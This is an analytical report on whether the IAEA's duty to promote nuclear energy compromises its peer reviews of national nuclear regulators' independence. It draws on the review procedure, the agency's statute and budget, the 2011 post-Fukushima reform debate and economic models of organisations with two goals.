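# Promotional mandates of international bodies that review regulators

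## How the IAEA reviews a national nuclear regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose statute commits it to expanding the peaceful use of atomic energy. It also organises reviews of national nuclear regulators, the public bodies that license and inspect nuclear plants and other users of radiation and can penalise them for breaking safety rules. Reviewers assess, among other things, whether a regulator is independent of those who promote nuclear power. This raises the question of whether governments and the public can trust a body charged with spreading a technology to say when a regulator is too close to that technology's promoters. The question gained much of its force from the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Less than four years earlier, an IAEA team had reviewed the Japanese regulator and concluded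 in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) that the country had a "comprehensive" legal framework for nuclear safety. People working on AI governance have taken up the question because governments that want firms to adopt AI are also setting up offices to test it, and the international bodies that might review those offices, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), favour adoption too.

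Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Even without bribery, a regulator that depends on the industry for technical knowledge, or answers to a minister who wants the plants to keep running, may become lenient over time without anyone intending it. A promotional mandate is a duty, written into a body's founding text or instructions, to expand the use of a technology or help an industry grow. In a peer review, nuclear safety regulators from some countries examine how their colleagues in another country work. The IAEA had reviewed regulators for many years through several overlapping services, which it combined in 2006 into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). On its *IRRS home* page, the agency counts 149 visits, or "missions", from 2006 to 2024.

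### The test of independence

Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) teams compare a country's laws and practices with the IAEA's safety standards. They do not look for regulatory capture by name, but the standards require effective independence, meaning that a regulator must be able to make and enforce decisions without pressure from interests that conflict with safety.

When the team went to Japan in 2007, the IAEA requirement in force was paragraph 2.2(2) of GS-R-1, published in 2000. It required a regulatory body to be effectively independent of organisations that promote nuclear technologies or run nuclear facilities, so that regulators could reach judgements and take enforcement action free of pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. The IAEA later replaced GS-R-1 with GSR Part 1, now in its revised edition, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*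 (2016). Requirement 4 of GSR Part 1 requires the government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from any entity whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. This wording would also cover bodies that don't promote nuclear technologies, such as a finance ministry that owns shares in a power company.

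The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, binds the states that have joined it, whereas the IAEA's standards bind a state only where it has agreed to apply them. Article 8(2) of the convention requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation between the functions of the regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. Because the requirement applies to functions, a government can argue that it complies even if its regulator is inside a pro-nuclear ministry, provided the ministry keeps the two functions apart. That argument is harder to make under GS-R-1, where the question is whether pressure reaches the people who make regulatory decisions.

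Legal independence from bodies that promote nuclear power is only part of what IAEA reviewers assess. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), the current manual for missions, cover independence in two review modules. In Module 1, reviewers ask whether the law protects the regulator from political and other interference, whether regulation and promotion are properly separate, and whether the regulator has the authority, staff and money to do its work. In Module 3, they ask whether the regulator stays independent in its daily dealings. A team can settle much of Module 1 by reading statutes and organisation charts. Regulatory capture would show mainly under Module 3, in licences granted too easily or violations let pass, and a visiting team has to judge these from what it can see and hear in a couple of weeks.

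### Invitation and scope

A government formally requests a mission from the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Nuclear Safety and Security, usually two to three years ahead. The IAEA may send a state a recommendation to consider a mission, with a draft proposal attached, but it cannot impose one. It regards a ten-year cycle as good practice and leaves the decision to the state. The European Union's nuclear safety directive requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, though not necessarily through the IAEA. NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, a nuclear trade press interview with two IAEA section heads, describes the service as the members' "preferred choice" for meeting this obligation.

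Any review service that depends on government invitations has a reason to be tactful, because a harsh report could discourage the next host. The IAEA would have this reason even if it had no interest in nuclear power. A mild IRRS report alone is therefore not evidence that the IAEA's promotional mandate softened it. To show that, a critic would have to identify an effect of the mandate beyond that of depending on invitations.

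An interest in seeing a country's nuclear programme succeed could influence the IAEA's review of the regulator when the agency is also assisting that programme. The IAEA offers a special module for countries embarking on nuclear power, and it gives many countries technical help. Where a host receives such help, the IAEA staff member who coordinates the mission must pay "due regard" to the agency's cooperation plan for that country when setting the mission's scope, and staff from the department that delivers the help may take part. There is a legitimate reason for this arrangement, since people who know the country can direct later aid to the gaps that reviewers find.

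The host country helps decide what the team examines. A full mission always includes policy discussions and ten core modules, two of which deal with independence. A government that wants to leave out agencies, facilities or activities must formally notify the IAEA. The mission then usually counts as limited in scope, although small exclusions of low-risk activities do not change its status. In 2007, Japan asked for a review of nuclear power plant safety that left out radiation protection. The host proposes the policy topics, and the IAEA may add its own. The regulator's independence is first on the agency's list of typical topics, with sub-points on separation from promoters, independent funding and the ability to make independent judgements during an accident.

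### Self-assessment and the choice of team

The host country assesses itself before the review team arrives, which can take nine months or longer. Its officials answer a set of questions for each module, based on IAEA standards, then analyse the answers and draft an initial action plan. Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator hold a preparatory meeting of about two days, normally at the regulator's headquarters. They settle the scope, policy topics and schedule there, and a host official and the coordinator sign the terms of reference. The team should receive the self-assessment and supporting documents at least two months before it arrives. As a last resort, the IAEA can postpone the mission if the material is too poor to review.

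The result depends a good deal on the host's self-assessment. The IAEA describes the mission as a peer verification of the host's findings, and reviewers use the self-assessment to guide their interviews, though they may depart from it on difficult or contentious points. This is an awkward way to start reviewing independence, because a captured regulator, or a ministry content with a weak one, would write the first account of whether the regulator is independent.

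The reviewers are mostly regulators from other countries. A typical team has 12 to 21 international experts, led by a senior regulator from an IAEA member state with another as deputy. Nobody from the host country may serve. The IAEA provides a coordinator, usually a deputy coordinator, an administrative assistant and, on large missions, a few staff who help reviewers apply the standards. IAEA staff can also act as reviewers where needed. The team that went to Tokyo was smaller, with ten experts from nine countries, two IAEA staff members and an assistant. André-Claude Lacoste of France led it, and Jukka Laaksonen of Finland was his deputy.

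The officials who form the judgement work for safety regulators at home and have no duty to spread nuclear power. This weakens the simplest charge against the IAEA, that its promotional mandate biases its reviews. If the mandate affects the verdict, it has to do so through the agency's staff, who influence the choice of reviewers. The IAEA coordinator recruits the leader and deputy leader together with the host country, then helps to pick the other members. The host can make specific requests about reviewers at the preparatory meeting. The guidelines require attention to conflicts of interest, but they leave the choice with the IAEA, in consultation with the government under review. A coordinator who wanted a smooth mission could favour diplomatic reviewers without changing any finding.

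Reviewers may have their own reasons to be lenient. The IAEA would like at least half of them to have served on an earlier mission or to have been a host's counterpart for one, so reviewers may judge colleagues who later judge them. This pressure comes from peer review itself and would remain even if the IAEA stopped promoting nuclear energy.

The staff who run missions belong to the agency's safety department, and a separate department handles nuclear energy. According to the IAEA Director General's report *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the two departments jointly organised three international conferences. One, in October 2024, discussed the conditions for accelerated, safe and secure deployment of small modular reactors (compact reactors intended to be built largely in factories). The safety department also ran a workshop in August 2024 to help Caribbean states organise and staff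 an effectively independent regulator. The joint conferences are evidence of contact between the departments, but not that the energy department has influenced any review.

### Two weeks in the host country

Missions now last 9 to 15 days; the one to Japan took six. At the opening meeting, the team leader tells the host's officials that the mission is not an inspection or audit. The IAEA also called the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" in the 2007 report, and described it as a way of mutual learning that accepts different national approaches.

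Reviewers gather evidence by reading documents, interviewing officials and watching the regulator at work, including on inspections at nuclear sites. The IAEA asks them to treat interviews as an exchange of views rather than an interrogation. It also prefers that they speak to plant operators without the regulator in the room, which is one of the few parts of the procedure that could reveal problems in the relationship between the two. The procedure gives reviewers no power to compel testimony or seize files. A team could see from the law that a ministry may overrule the regulator, but it would be much less likely to learn that a ministry official had telephoned to ask for a licence to be approved, unless somebody mentioned it.

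The review team meets every evening to compare observations and work out its findings. The host's liaison officer, a senior member of the regulator's staff, attends. This catches factual mistakes early, and also means the reviewers discuss the regulator's faults in front of one of its officials.

Findings come in three kinds, and the IAEA sets a definition for each:

| Finding | When reviewers use it | Form of words |
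|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Arrangements to meet an IAEA Safety Requirement are missing, incomplete or inadequately implemented | "should" |
| Suggestion | Reviewers see room for improvement not directly related to a failure to meet a Requirement | "should consider" |
| Good practice | The regulator does something outstanding that others could copy | none set |

The manual leaves reviewers little room to choose between a recommendation and a suggestion. They must issue a recommendation for every failure they identify against a Safety Requirement, and the deputy team leader and the IAEA deputy coordinator share the task of checking that they have. Effective independence is a Safety Requirement, so under the 2018 rules a team that concludes a regulator lacks it must issue a recommendation. Reviewers can still be lenient in deciding whether the facts amount to a failure. The deputy coordinator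 is also responsible for correcting reviewers who misread a requirement, which gives IAEA staff a say in that decision.

Findings on independence are usually addressed to governments, because only a government or parliament can change where a regulator sits or who funds it. The team leader must also ensure that recommendations to the government are "realistically achievable". This is sensible, since nobody gains from advice that a parliament will never adopt, but separating a regulator from a powerful ministry may look unachievable in the countries where it is most needed.

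In the 2007 report, the IAEA warned that the number of recommendations, suggestions and good practices does not measure a regulator's status, and that nobody should compare the numbers between countries. The caution is fair, because missions differ in scope and reviewers differ in strictness. These differences also make the service harder to check from outside, since a researcher who wants to know whether missions are more lenient with some kinds of country has to read what each finding is about instead of just counting them.

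### From draft to publication

The reviewers write their sections day by day, and the IAEA coordinator, the deputy team leader and the assistant assemble them into a preliminary report. On the standard schedule, the host receives this draft on the second Tuesday and returns written comments by noon on Wednesday. The team then revises the draft, and on Thursday it discusses the findings with the host if necessary and hands over the final draft. At the exit meeting on Friday, the team leader presents the main results and an IAEA official closes the mission with a statement.

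According to the IAEA, the team has the final decision on its conclusions, and the host's comments after the mission may correct facts but not change the agreed recommendations and suggestions. The host can argue its case earlier, before the wording is settled, because the manual encourages reviewers to show provisional findings to their counterparts as soon as the team has agreed them. The coordinator also needs the agency's approval before sending the draft for comment and again before issuing the final report, which the team leader must approve as well. The manual does not limit what the agency may object to at those two points, so an IAEA manager who disliked a finding on independence could press for different wording, though this is not evidence that anyone has.

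The public usually hears about a review first from the IAEA, whose press officer writes a press release from the report's executive summary and publishes it after the exit meeting. The full report takes longer. The mission to Japan ended on 30 June 2007, and its report is dated 20 December. For the first 90 days after the IAEA sends the final version, the host decides who else may see it. The IAEA then publishes it unless the host asks to keep it restricted. A government can therefore suppress an embarrassing report while the press release stays online. The foreign regulators have less control over the press release than over any other step, although the team leader and the coordinator supply the summary it is based on.

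The host then updates its plan of action and, if it follows the IAEA's advice, invites a follow-up mission two to four years later. The reviewers, preferably the same people, mark each earlier finding as open, closed, or closed on the basis of progress made and confidence that the work will be finished in time. Follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 dealt with 669 recommendations and suggestions. The IAEA says just under 85 per cent were closed, with individual countries ranging from 50 to 98 per cent. That rate is high for advice that nobody can enforce, but it includes findings closed on confidence before the work was complete, and it covers only states that invited the reviewers back. National authorities alone decide whether to act, so a government is free to reject a recommendation on its regulator's independence.

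## What the IAEA's statute, budget and public statements show

The IAEA reviews regulators only by invitation because its members never gave it a stronger power over nuclear safety, though they did give it a firm duty to promote nuclear technology. Both decisions date from the agency's Statute, the founding treaty that 81 countries approved in 1956.

### The Statute and the bargain behind it

Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity worldwide. The agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance is not used for military purposes. Article II does not mention nuclear plant safety.

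Safety appears in Article III, which lists what the agency may do. Article III.A.6 allows it to set safety standards to protect health and minimise danger to life and property, in consultation with other United Nations bodies. The agency applies these standards to its own operations and to projects it assists, but it may apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only if that state asks. Article III.A.5, as reproduced on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, sets a similar condition for safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

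The wording supports two readings. Critics can read it as a ranking, with promotion as the agency's purpose and safety as one of its permitted activities. A defender could answer that the functions in Article III exist to serve the objective in Article II, and that a reactor accident does not contribute to health or prosperity, so the agency properly fulfills its promotional duty only by promoting safe nuclear energy.

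The arrangement grew out of a bargain over weapons. In 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would spread civilian uses of nuclear energy. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich follows the negotiations in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), which she discusses with Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. Poorer countries wanted what they took to be a key technology of the future, and some regarded inspections as "great power imperialism". Industrialised countries worried that inspectors would spy on their companies. Governments joined mainly for the technical help and accepted some inspection along with it. Safeguards became a central task only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

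Historians who write about the IAEA's "dual mandate" therefore usually mean promotion and weapons control. Toshihiro Higuchi of Georgetown University, who reviewed Roehrlich's book, calls promotion and safety the agency's "other dual mandate" and notes that the book has relatively little about it. He thinks this is understandable because the agency played a minor part in safety, which governments considered their own business.

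The IAEA's founders expected it to inspect installations against its safety standards much as it inspected for diversion to weapons, according to *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017), a conference paper by a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. The agency gave up this aim in the 1970s because no treaty obliged states to submit to such inspections. It had also been trying since the 1960s to make its standards legally binding, but its Board never agreed.

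### One Director General, two departments

The IAEA has separate departments for nuclear energy and for safety, but a single Director General heads both and appoints their staff. The Director General answers to a Board of Governors of 35 countries and to the General Conference, where all members have a seat. The arrangement resembles a national regulator inside a pro-nuclear ministry, where the two functions are separate but report to the same minister. An IAEA review team that found this in a member state would want to know whether pressure from the minister reached the safety staff. The comparison is imperfect because the IAEA licenses no reactors and its review teams consist mostly of foreign regulators.

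Nuclear power does not dominate the IAEA's spending. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets out a planned operating budget of €436.1 million for 2026, funded almost entirely by compulsory contributions. The agency also hopes to raise voluntary money for activities this budget doesn't cover, and it runs a separately funded technical cooperation programme that gives countries equipment, training and advice. The table compares the operating budget with the total the agency needs for its plans, including capital spending.

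| Programme | Operating budget, 2026 | All planned resources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | €47.7m (11%) | €91.3m (12%) |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | €48.5m (11%) | €152.8m (20%) |
| Nuclear safety and security | €42.8m (10%) | €139.1m (18%) |
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | €171.4m (39%) | €223.7m (29%) |
| Policy, management and administration | €94.6m (22%) | €117.3m (15%) |
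| Management of technical cooperation | €31.1m (7%) | €34.6m (5%) |

These headings measure promotion only roughly, because the nuclear power programme includes waste management, the dismantling of old plants and basic science, and the safety programme includes protection against theft and sabotage. Two narrower budget lines make a better comparison. The agency allots €11.0 million to nuclear power itself and €12.2 million to the safety of nuclear installations.

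Technical cooperation, which critics often treat as the promotional arm, mostly concerns things other than reactors. The agency expects to have €129.1 million for it in 2026, of which about 58 per cent is for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. Safety and security receive 26 per cent, and nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science together receive 15 per cent. A government that values this help may have no plans for a nuclear plant.

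Spending shares are weak evidence about influence, because a few senior officials can promote nuclear power at very little cost. The source of the money may matter more. The agency hopes to raise €43.0 million from donors for nuclear security, the largest operating item it wants them to fund, compared with €7.3 million for nuclear security in the regular budget. It also intends to look for private finance and "non-traditional donors". Gifts from reactor vendors would create a more direct conflict of interest than anything in Article II.

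### The case for expansion since 2023

Article II leaves the Director General to decide how prominently to promote nuclear power. The agency lowered the public profile of its promotional work after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Akira Kurosaki of Fukushima University, another of Roehrlich's reviewers, describes a similar retreat from advocacy after 2011.

Rafael Grossi, who became Director General in 2019, has been much less reserved. In his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, he credits nuclear technology with "clean and precise solutions" and welcomes the growing number of countries that want nuclear power to help limit climate change. In the same budget, the agency calls the inclusion of nuclear energy in the outcome of the 2023 United Nations climate conference "historic" and cites the first Nuclear Energy Summit, held in Brussels in 2024, as further confirmation of nuclear power's role.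 Its staff help interested governments fit nuclear power into their energy strategies, partly through the Atoms4NetZero initiative. They also support the deployment of small modular reactors.

In June 2025 the IAEA signed an agreement with the World Bank to support nuclear energy in developing countries. The bank had just ended its long refusal to finance nuclear power. The agreement could give the agency a more specific interest in how a regulator's review turns out, since lenders might hesitate to lend to a country whose regulator had received a damning report. But lenders could also lose money if a plant is badly run, so they may want the agency's reviewers to be strict.

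Grossi presents nuclear expansion as making safety more necessary. In the same foreword he argues that countries' pledges to triple nuclear capacity will increase demand for safeguards, and he expects the same for the agency's other services. The regular budget is not growing to match, because members agreed to hold it at the 2025 level in cash terms, without the 3.8 per cent a year that the agency had calculated for rising prices. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries speaking together with China, complained that the draft for 2027 repeated this real-terms cut. The EU objected that the same draft relied too heavily on voluntary money for nuclear security. If the shortage lasts, the agency will be encouraging more countries to build reactors while its money for checking on their regulators loses value.

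### The critics

Accusations of bias grew louder after Chernobyl, when the agency tried to reassure the world about reactor safety and the effects of radiation. Critics said it put nuclear power before health. Higuchi, drawing on Roehrlich's account, explains that the safeguards system depended on the promise of civilian nuclear power, which countries without nuclear weapons received in return for forgoing them. The agency therefore had a reason to play down the accident whether or not its staff cared about reactor sales. However, these accusations concerned the agency's own assessment of a disaster, and the IRRS did not yet exist.

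Maria Rentetzi, a historian of science who introduces the roundtable on Roehrlich's book, sees no paradox in the agency's two tasks, because in her view safety rules were part of how it promoted nuclear power. She and Angela Creager have argued that the early IAEA set out to become the dominant supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines, and so to create a body of nuclear law that could support the industry's growth. If she is right, a reviewer could apply the standards honestly and still reach a verdict that suits the industry. However, her argument is about the agency's early years, and the current requirement of effective independence, which obliges governments to keep promoters away from the regulator, is hard to explain as a favour to industry.

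Critics who object in principle to combining promotion with oversight can cite an American precedent. Common Dreams (2012), a left-wing news site, recalled after Fukushima that Congress had abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it was a conflict of interest for one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

Another dispute arose later over Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. The IAEA reviewed the plan at Japan's request and found that it met the agency's safety standards. Roehrlich notes that the positive review caused public controversy in August 2023, especially in South Korea. People who already suspected that the standards favoured the industry had little reason to be reassured by the IAEA's finding. The controversy is good evidence that an IAEA verdict does not settle a dispute with a sceptical neighbour, but it is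 not evidence that the verdict was wrong. Distrust of the Japanese government could have caused much of the reaction.

The most complete remedy would be to remove promotion from the Statute. Article II still contains the promotional duty, so no request to remove it has succeeded. Under Article XVIII, two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members, or 120 of 180, must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Hibbs describes technical cooperation, which rests on Article II, as the main reason the great majority of states belong to the agency. Most of the governments whose consent is needed would therefore be voting against their main reason for belonging.

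A narrower amendment might require less of them. Only about 5 per cent of technical cooperation money in 2026 falls under the budget line for nuclear power, so the agency could in principle stop promoting nuclear electricity and keep nearly all of its work on medicine, food and water. Countries that are planning reactors and want the IAEA's help would still be hard to persuade.

### The defence

Roehrlich defends the agency's combination of promotion and safeguards because she thinks promotion kept member states from leaving. She argues that states accept safeguards partly because the agency gives them something tangible in return. Without that, in her view, an agency that mainly inspected poorer countries would have looked like a cartel of the superpowers. The shared technical work also gave experts and diplomats from hostile states a reason to meet. She concludes that combining the two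 tasks, though apparently a weakness, contributed to the agency's success.

Kurosaki questions how much this proves. Roehrlich defines success as the agency surviving and keeping its legitimacy. She does not try to measure whether it prevented any country from acquiring weapons, and she does not establish what would have happened if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. Roehrlich replies that this is mostly an academic question, because the Statute commits the agency to both tasks and it has to keep the trust of members who value one or the other. She explains why the IAEA could not easily have chosen differently but does not resolve Kurosaki's doubt about cause and effect.

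There is limited historical evidence that states admit reviewers because they also receive help, as supporters of the IAEA can claim by extending the argument to safety. The agency had been offering technical help for almost thirty years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, yet Higuchi reports that few members were willing to submit their nuclear power programmes to its review afterwards. Rich countries with large reactor fleets also need little technical cooperation, so it cannot be why they invite reviewers. Hibbs offers another explanation, which is that governments that sell reactors routinely urge newcomer states to host IAEA reviews, and a state that refused might make its own people suspect it was hiding something. This incentive would remain if the agency stopped promoting nuclear power, provided the public still trusted its reviews.

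Hibbs also doubts that the agency pushes countries into nuclear power before they are ready. In 2006 he attended a four-day IAEA seminar for about two dozen states newly interested in the technology. Beforehand, the leader of an East African delegation told him that his country aimed to have its first nuclear plant in ten years. By the end, the leader thought it would take thirty. Hibbs offers this as a sign of prudence, and it does count against the view that the agency promotes nuclear power to any country that asks. But this is a single anecdote, and it is easier to tell a country that a plant will take longer than to tell a government that its regulator is not independent.

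*Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay, 2012), based on a two-and-a-half-year study that included interviews with current and former officials, describes the IAEA more generally as a "disinterested promoter" of nuclear energy. Findlay's reasons are that the agency is independent of the industry and supports nuclear power only where it is appropriate and affordable and the country has reached the necessary milestones. Unlike a vendor or a plant owner, the IAEA earns no profit from a new reactor. But an organisation can want its field to grow without earning money from it, and the agency's importance rises with the number of countries that use nuclear power.

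### The plan for committed reviews

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano asked governments for much stronger powers of review. According to the IAEA's text of his speech to ministers in Vienna, countries with nuclear power would agree to regular reviews of their plants, emergency preparations and regulators. The world's 440 reactors were too many to visit quickly, so he suggested that the agency choose plants at random and review about one in ten over three years. Every operator would then know that a visit was possible. All member states would receive the reports, and follow-up missions would check whether the host had acted on them. The IAEA (2011) explained that governments could consent in advance, without changing existing treaties. The chairs' summaries of the conference also record a suggestion, not made by the IAEA, that the IRRS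 become mandatory for every country operating or building nuclear plants, with public results.

Most of this was dropped over the summer. Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported that the agency had dropped the target of one reactor in ten and the random selection, and that a later draft added the word "voluntarily". The Board adopted the plan by consensus on 13 September, and all 151 members endorsed it at the General Conference nine days later, as the IAEA (2011) announced. Under the final text, reviews could take place only "upon request", according to DW's *'Too weak'* (2011).

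Dahl, reporting on the Board meeting for Reuters, named the United States, India, China and Pakistan among the countries that resisted any move towards mandatory outside inspections. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed that the plan did not go further. Unnamed diplomats in Energy Daily's *Post-Fukushima UN action plan approved* blamed American pressure above all. In June, the French ecology minister, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, had attributed the resistance to some countries being wary "for reasons of sovereignty", according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*. Hibbs wrote in 2017 that powerful states had defeated the proposal.

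This episode weakens the case that the promotional mandate is the main problem with IAEA reviews, because the IAEA, which has a duty to promote nuclear power, asked for more scrutiny and national governments refused it. Support for nuclear power does not explain which governments refused, since the stronger plan was backed by both France, which had one of the largest reactor fleets in the world, and Germany, which was closing its reactors. Carleton University (2012) quoted Findlay as saying that "as usual, member states are reluctant to give up their sovereignty". His report, which Harvard's Belfer Center also published, describes the agency's safety role as hobbled by members' reluctance to accept mandatory measures and pay for the work.

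Burns (2012), a former general counsel of the US nuclear regulator, is more comfortable with the outcome. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, he considers the reliance on existing treaties and peer review modest but pragmatic, because the accident exposed too little vigilance in applying accepted principles rather than a gap in the principles. That is a fair description of what went wrong, but it weakens the case for voluntary reviews, since the governments least vigilant about their regulators are the least likely to invite one.

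Sovereignty therefore better explains why reviews are voluntary, why some countries put them off and why nobody can enforce the findings. It explains much less about what reviewers write once a government has let them in. Amano was asking for more reviews, not necessarily harsher ones, and a promoter could want many reviews because each adds to public confidence. He told the ministers that their conference was "crucial for the future of nuclear power".

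The aim of promoting nuclear power can push a reviewing agency in opposite directions. An accident in one country can turn voters elsewhere against reactors, so a promoter has good reason to want weak regulators exposed early, but it also has reason to avoid a report that would stall a particular country's programme. The Statute, the budget and Grossi's speeches therefore show that the IAEA has a motive to care about the results of its reviews, but not whether any given review was too lenient. The agency's advocacy has risen and fallen while Article II has stayed the same, so researchers could check whether findings on independence became milder in years of stronger promotion, though changes in the standards and the review manual would complicate the comparison. A more direct test would compare what reviewers wrote about a regulator with its real condition, in a case where that condition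 later became public.

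## What models of organisations with two goals predict

Economists and legal scholars have modelled conflicts like the IAEA's in employment contracts, expert advice and American government agencies. Their models help show when an organisation will neglect one of its goals and how far its audience can correct for that.

### Effort moves to what outsiders can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. The worker decides how to divide limited attention among the tasks, so if the employer pays a bonus for one, the worker gives less attention to the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

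When a worker has two tasks, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one of them well. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is, and that work done without any care is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides it between punctuality and care. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does better to offer no bonus.

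Governments can count the IAEA's missions, its agreements and the findings that host countries have closed. They can hardly tell whether a team judged a regulator's independence correctly, because capture may stay hidden for years. If governments reward the agency for these numbers, the model predicts many missions and a high closure rate, with less effort on hard questions about independence. An agency with no promotional mandate would respond the same way to the same rewards. The mandate makes the problem worse if promotion and reviewing compete for the same people's attention, or if a critical review undoes promotional work.

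A promotional mandate could also help reviews. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two tasks can make each other easier, and rewarding one then improves the other. IAEA staff who help a country plan its first reactor may learn things about its regulator that reviewers would miss in a two-week visit.

When tasks do compete, the two economists recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. They also show that an employer has more reason to forbid outside activities when performance in the main job is hard to measure. By the same logic, a rule that kept IAEA review staff out of promotional events would do more good than a reward for each completed review. The agency's separate departments partly achieve this.

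Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the argument to US federal agencies, with Congress as the employer. He predicts that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. The National Park Service, for example, must both protect the parks' natural resources and provide for visitors, and visits are easier to measure than conservation. Congress can't be sure that officials share its aims, so it rewards what it can observe. Agencies can therefore underperform on the less measurable goals even if their officials fully share Congress's aims and haven't been captured.

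Biber concedes that Congress can use only cruder incentives than a private employer. It can cut a budget or summon an agency head to an unpleasant hearing, but these take up politicians' time. He also assumes a single employer, to keep the analysis manageable. The IAEA's members want different things from it, so the pull towards measurable results is probably weaker than in a company, and any one government is probably less able to correct it.

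Biber's remedies include splitting an agency, forcing it to develop better measures, and having a second agency watch the first. The second agency can either comment on the first one's decisions or make binding rulings. Binding rulings are more effective at securing a minimum standard, but they bring lawsuits and other drawbacks. An IRRS mission is closer to the weaker version, since its team can only comment. Unlike the outside agency Biber has in mind, the IAEA has a promotional goal of its own.

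### Why opposing advocates can help

Having one agency watch another resembles a court case in which each side has its own lawyer. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why separate advocates can work better than a single neutral investigator. In their model, someone has to look for evidence for two opposing causes, and pay can depend only on the decision that follows. If a lone investigator finds evidence for both causes, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if nobody had looked. The investigator therefore has little reason to search for both. An advocate who gains only when one cause wins has a clear reason to search for evidence in its favour.

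Hiring one investigator to research both causes can cost much more than hiring two advocates. In a simplified version of the model, each search takes one unit of effort and has a 30 per cent chance of finding something. Two advocates will both search if each expects to earn one unit, or two in total. A lone investigator who earns a reward when either cause wins must expect to earn 3.5 units before the second search is worthwhile, because success in that search may cancel success in the first. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in which pay can depend on the information itself, also concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

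Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their cause, so a system that relies on them needs opponents who can find that evidence and a judge who favours neither side. Inside the IAEA, the energy department could argue for a country's nuclear programme while the safety department argued against the country's regulator. But the judge would be the Director General, who is bound by the promotional mandate.

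Pressure on a reviewer may also come almost entirely from one side. Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (*Texas Law Review*, 2010) examines this problem in American regulators, where a well-organised industry faces a scattered public. The industry has more money to challenge decisions and lobby legislators, holds much of the information the regulator needs, and can offer officials their next job. Barkow argues that protecting agency heads from dismissal, the usual American mark of independence, does less against such pressure than measures such as secure funding, limits on later employment, and public advocates within the agency. During an IRRS mission, the host government, its regulator and any country hoping to sell it a reactor would all usually prefer a favourable report, and no participant has the job of arguing for a harsh one.

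Barkow's remedies are meant to prevent capture. In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to her article, Bagley considers what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. He argues that politicians need good information and political will to fix such an agency, and proposes a body within the US executive branch that would look for capture on its own initiative and document it. An IRRS team, which comes only when invited, can supply some of the information but not the political will.

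Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when experts find it burdensome to disclose evidence, each may disclose less because they expect others to speak, which can leave the audience worse off. Outside reviewers with no interest in promotion can also miss a great deal. According to Doremus (2022), in *Through Another's Eyes*, several external reviews of the US offshore drilling regulator's environmental analysis did not uncover its problems before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. A review that misses capture is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer wanted the industry to grow.

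### Advice from an interested expert

A reviewer who has found a problem must still decide how much of it to report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model an expert who may send any message to a less informed listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the expert reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

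An example with invented numbers shows why exact reports become unreliable. Suppose a regulator's independence is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the reviewer wants public confidence to be 0.1 higher than the truth justifies. If the public took exact scores at face value, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each, and the public would learn to subtract it.

Two vague verdicts can remain credible, however. Suppose the reviewer writes "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "adequate" for anything above. The public then assumes the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A reviewer who sees exactly 0.3 would like the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either word suits it equally. Below 0.3 the reviewer prefers "weak", and above it "adequate". The critical verdict is therefore more precise than the favourable one, which covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the reviewer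 wants confidence to be 0.25 or more above the truth, no boundary works and the verdict carries no information.
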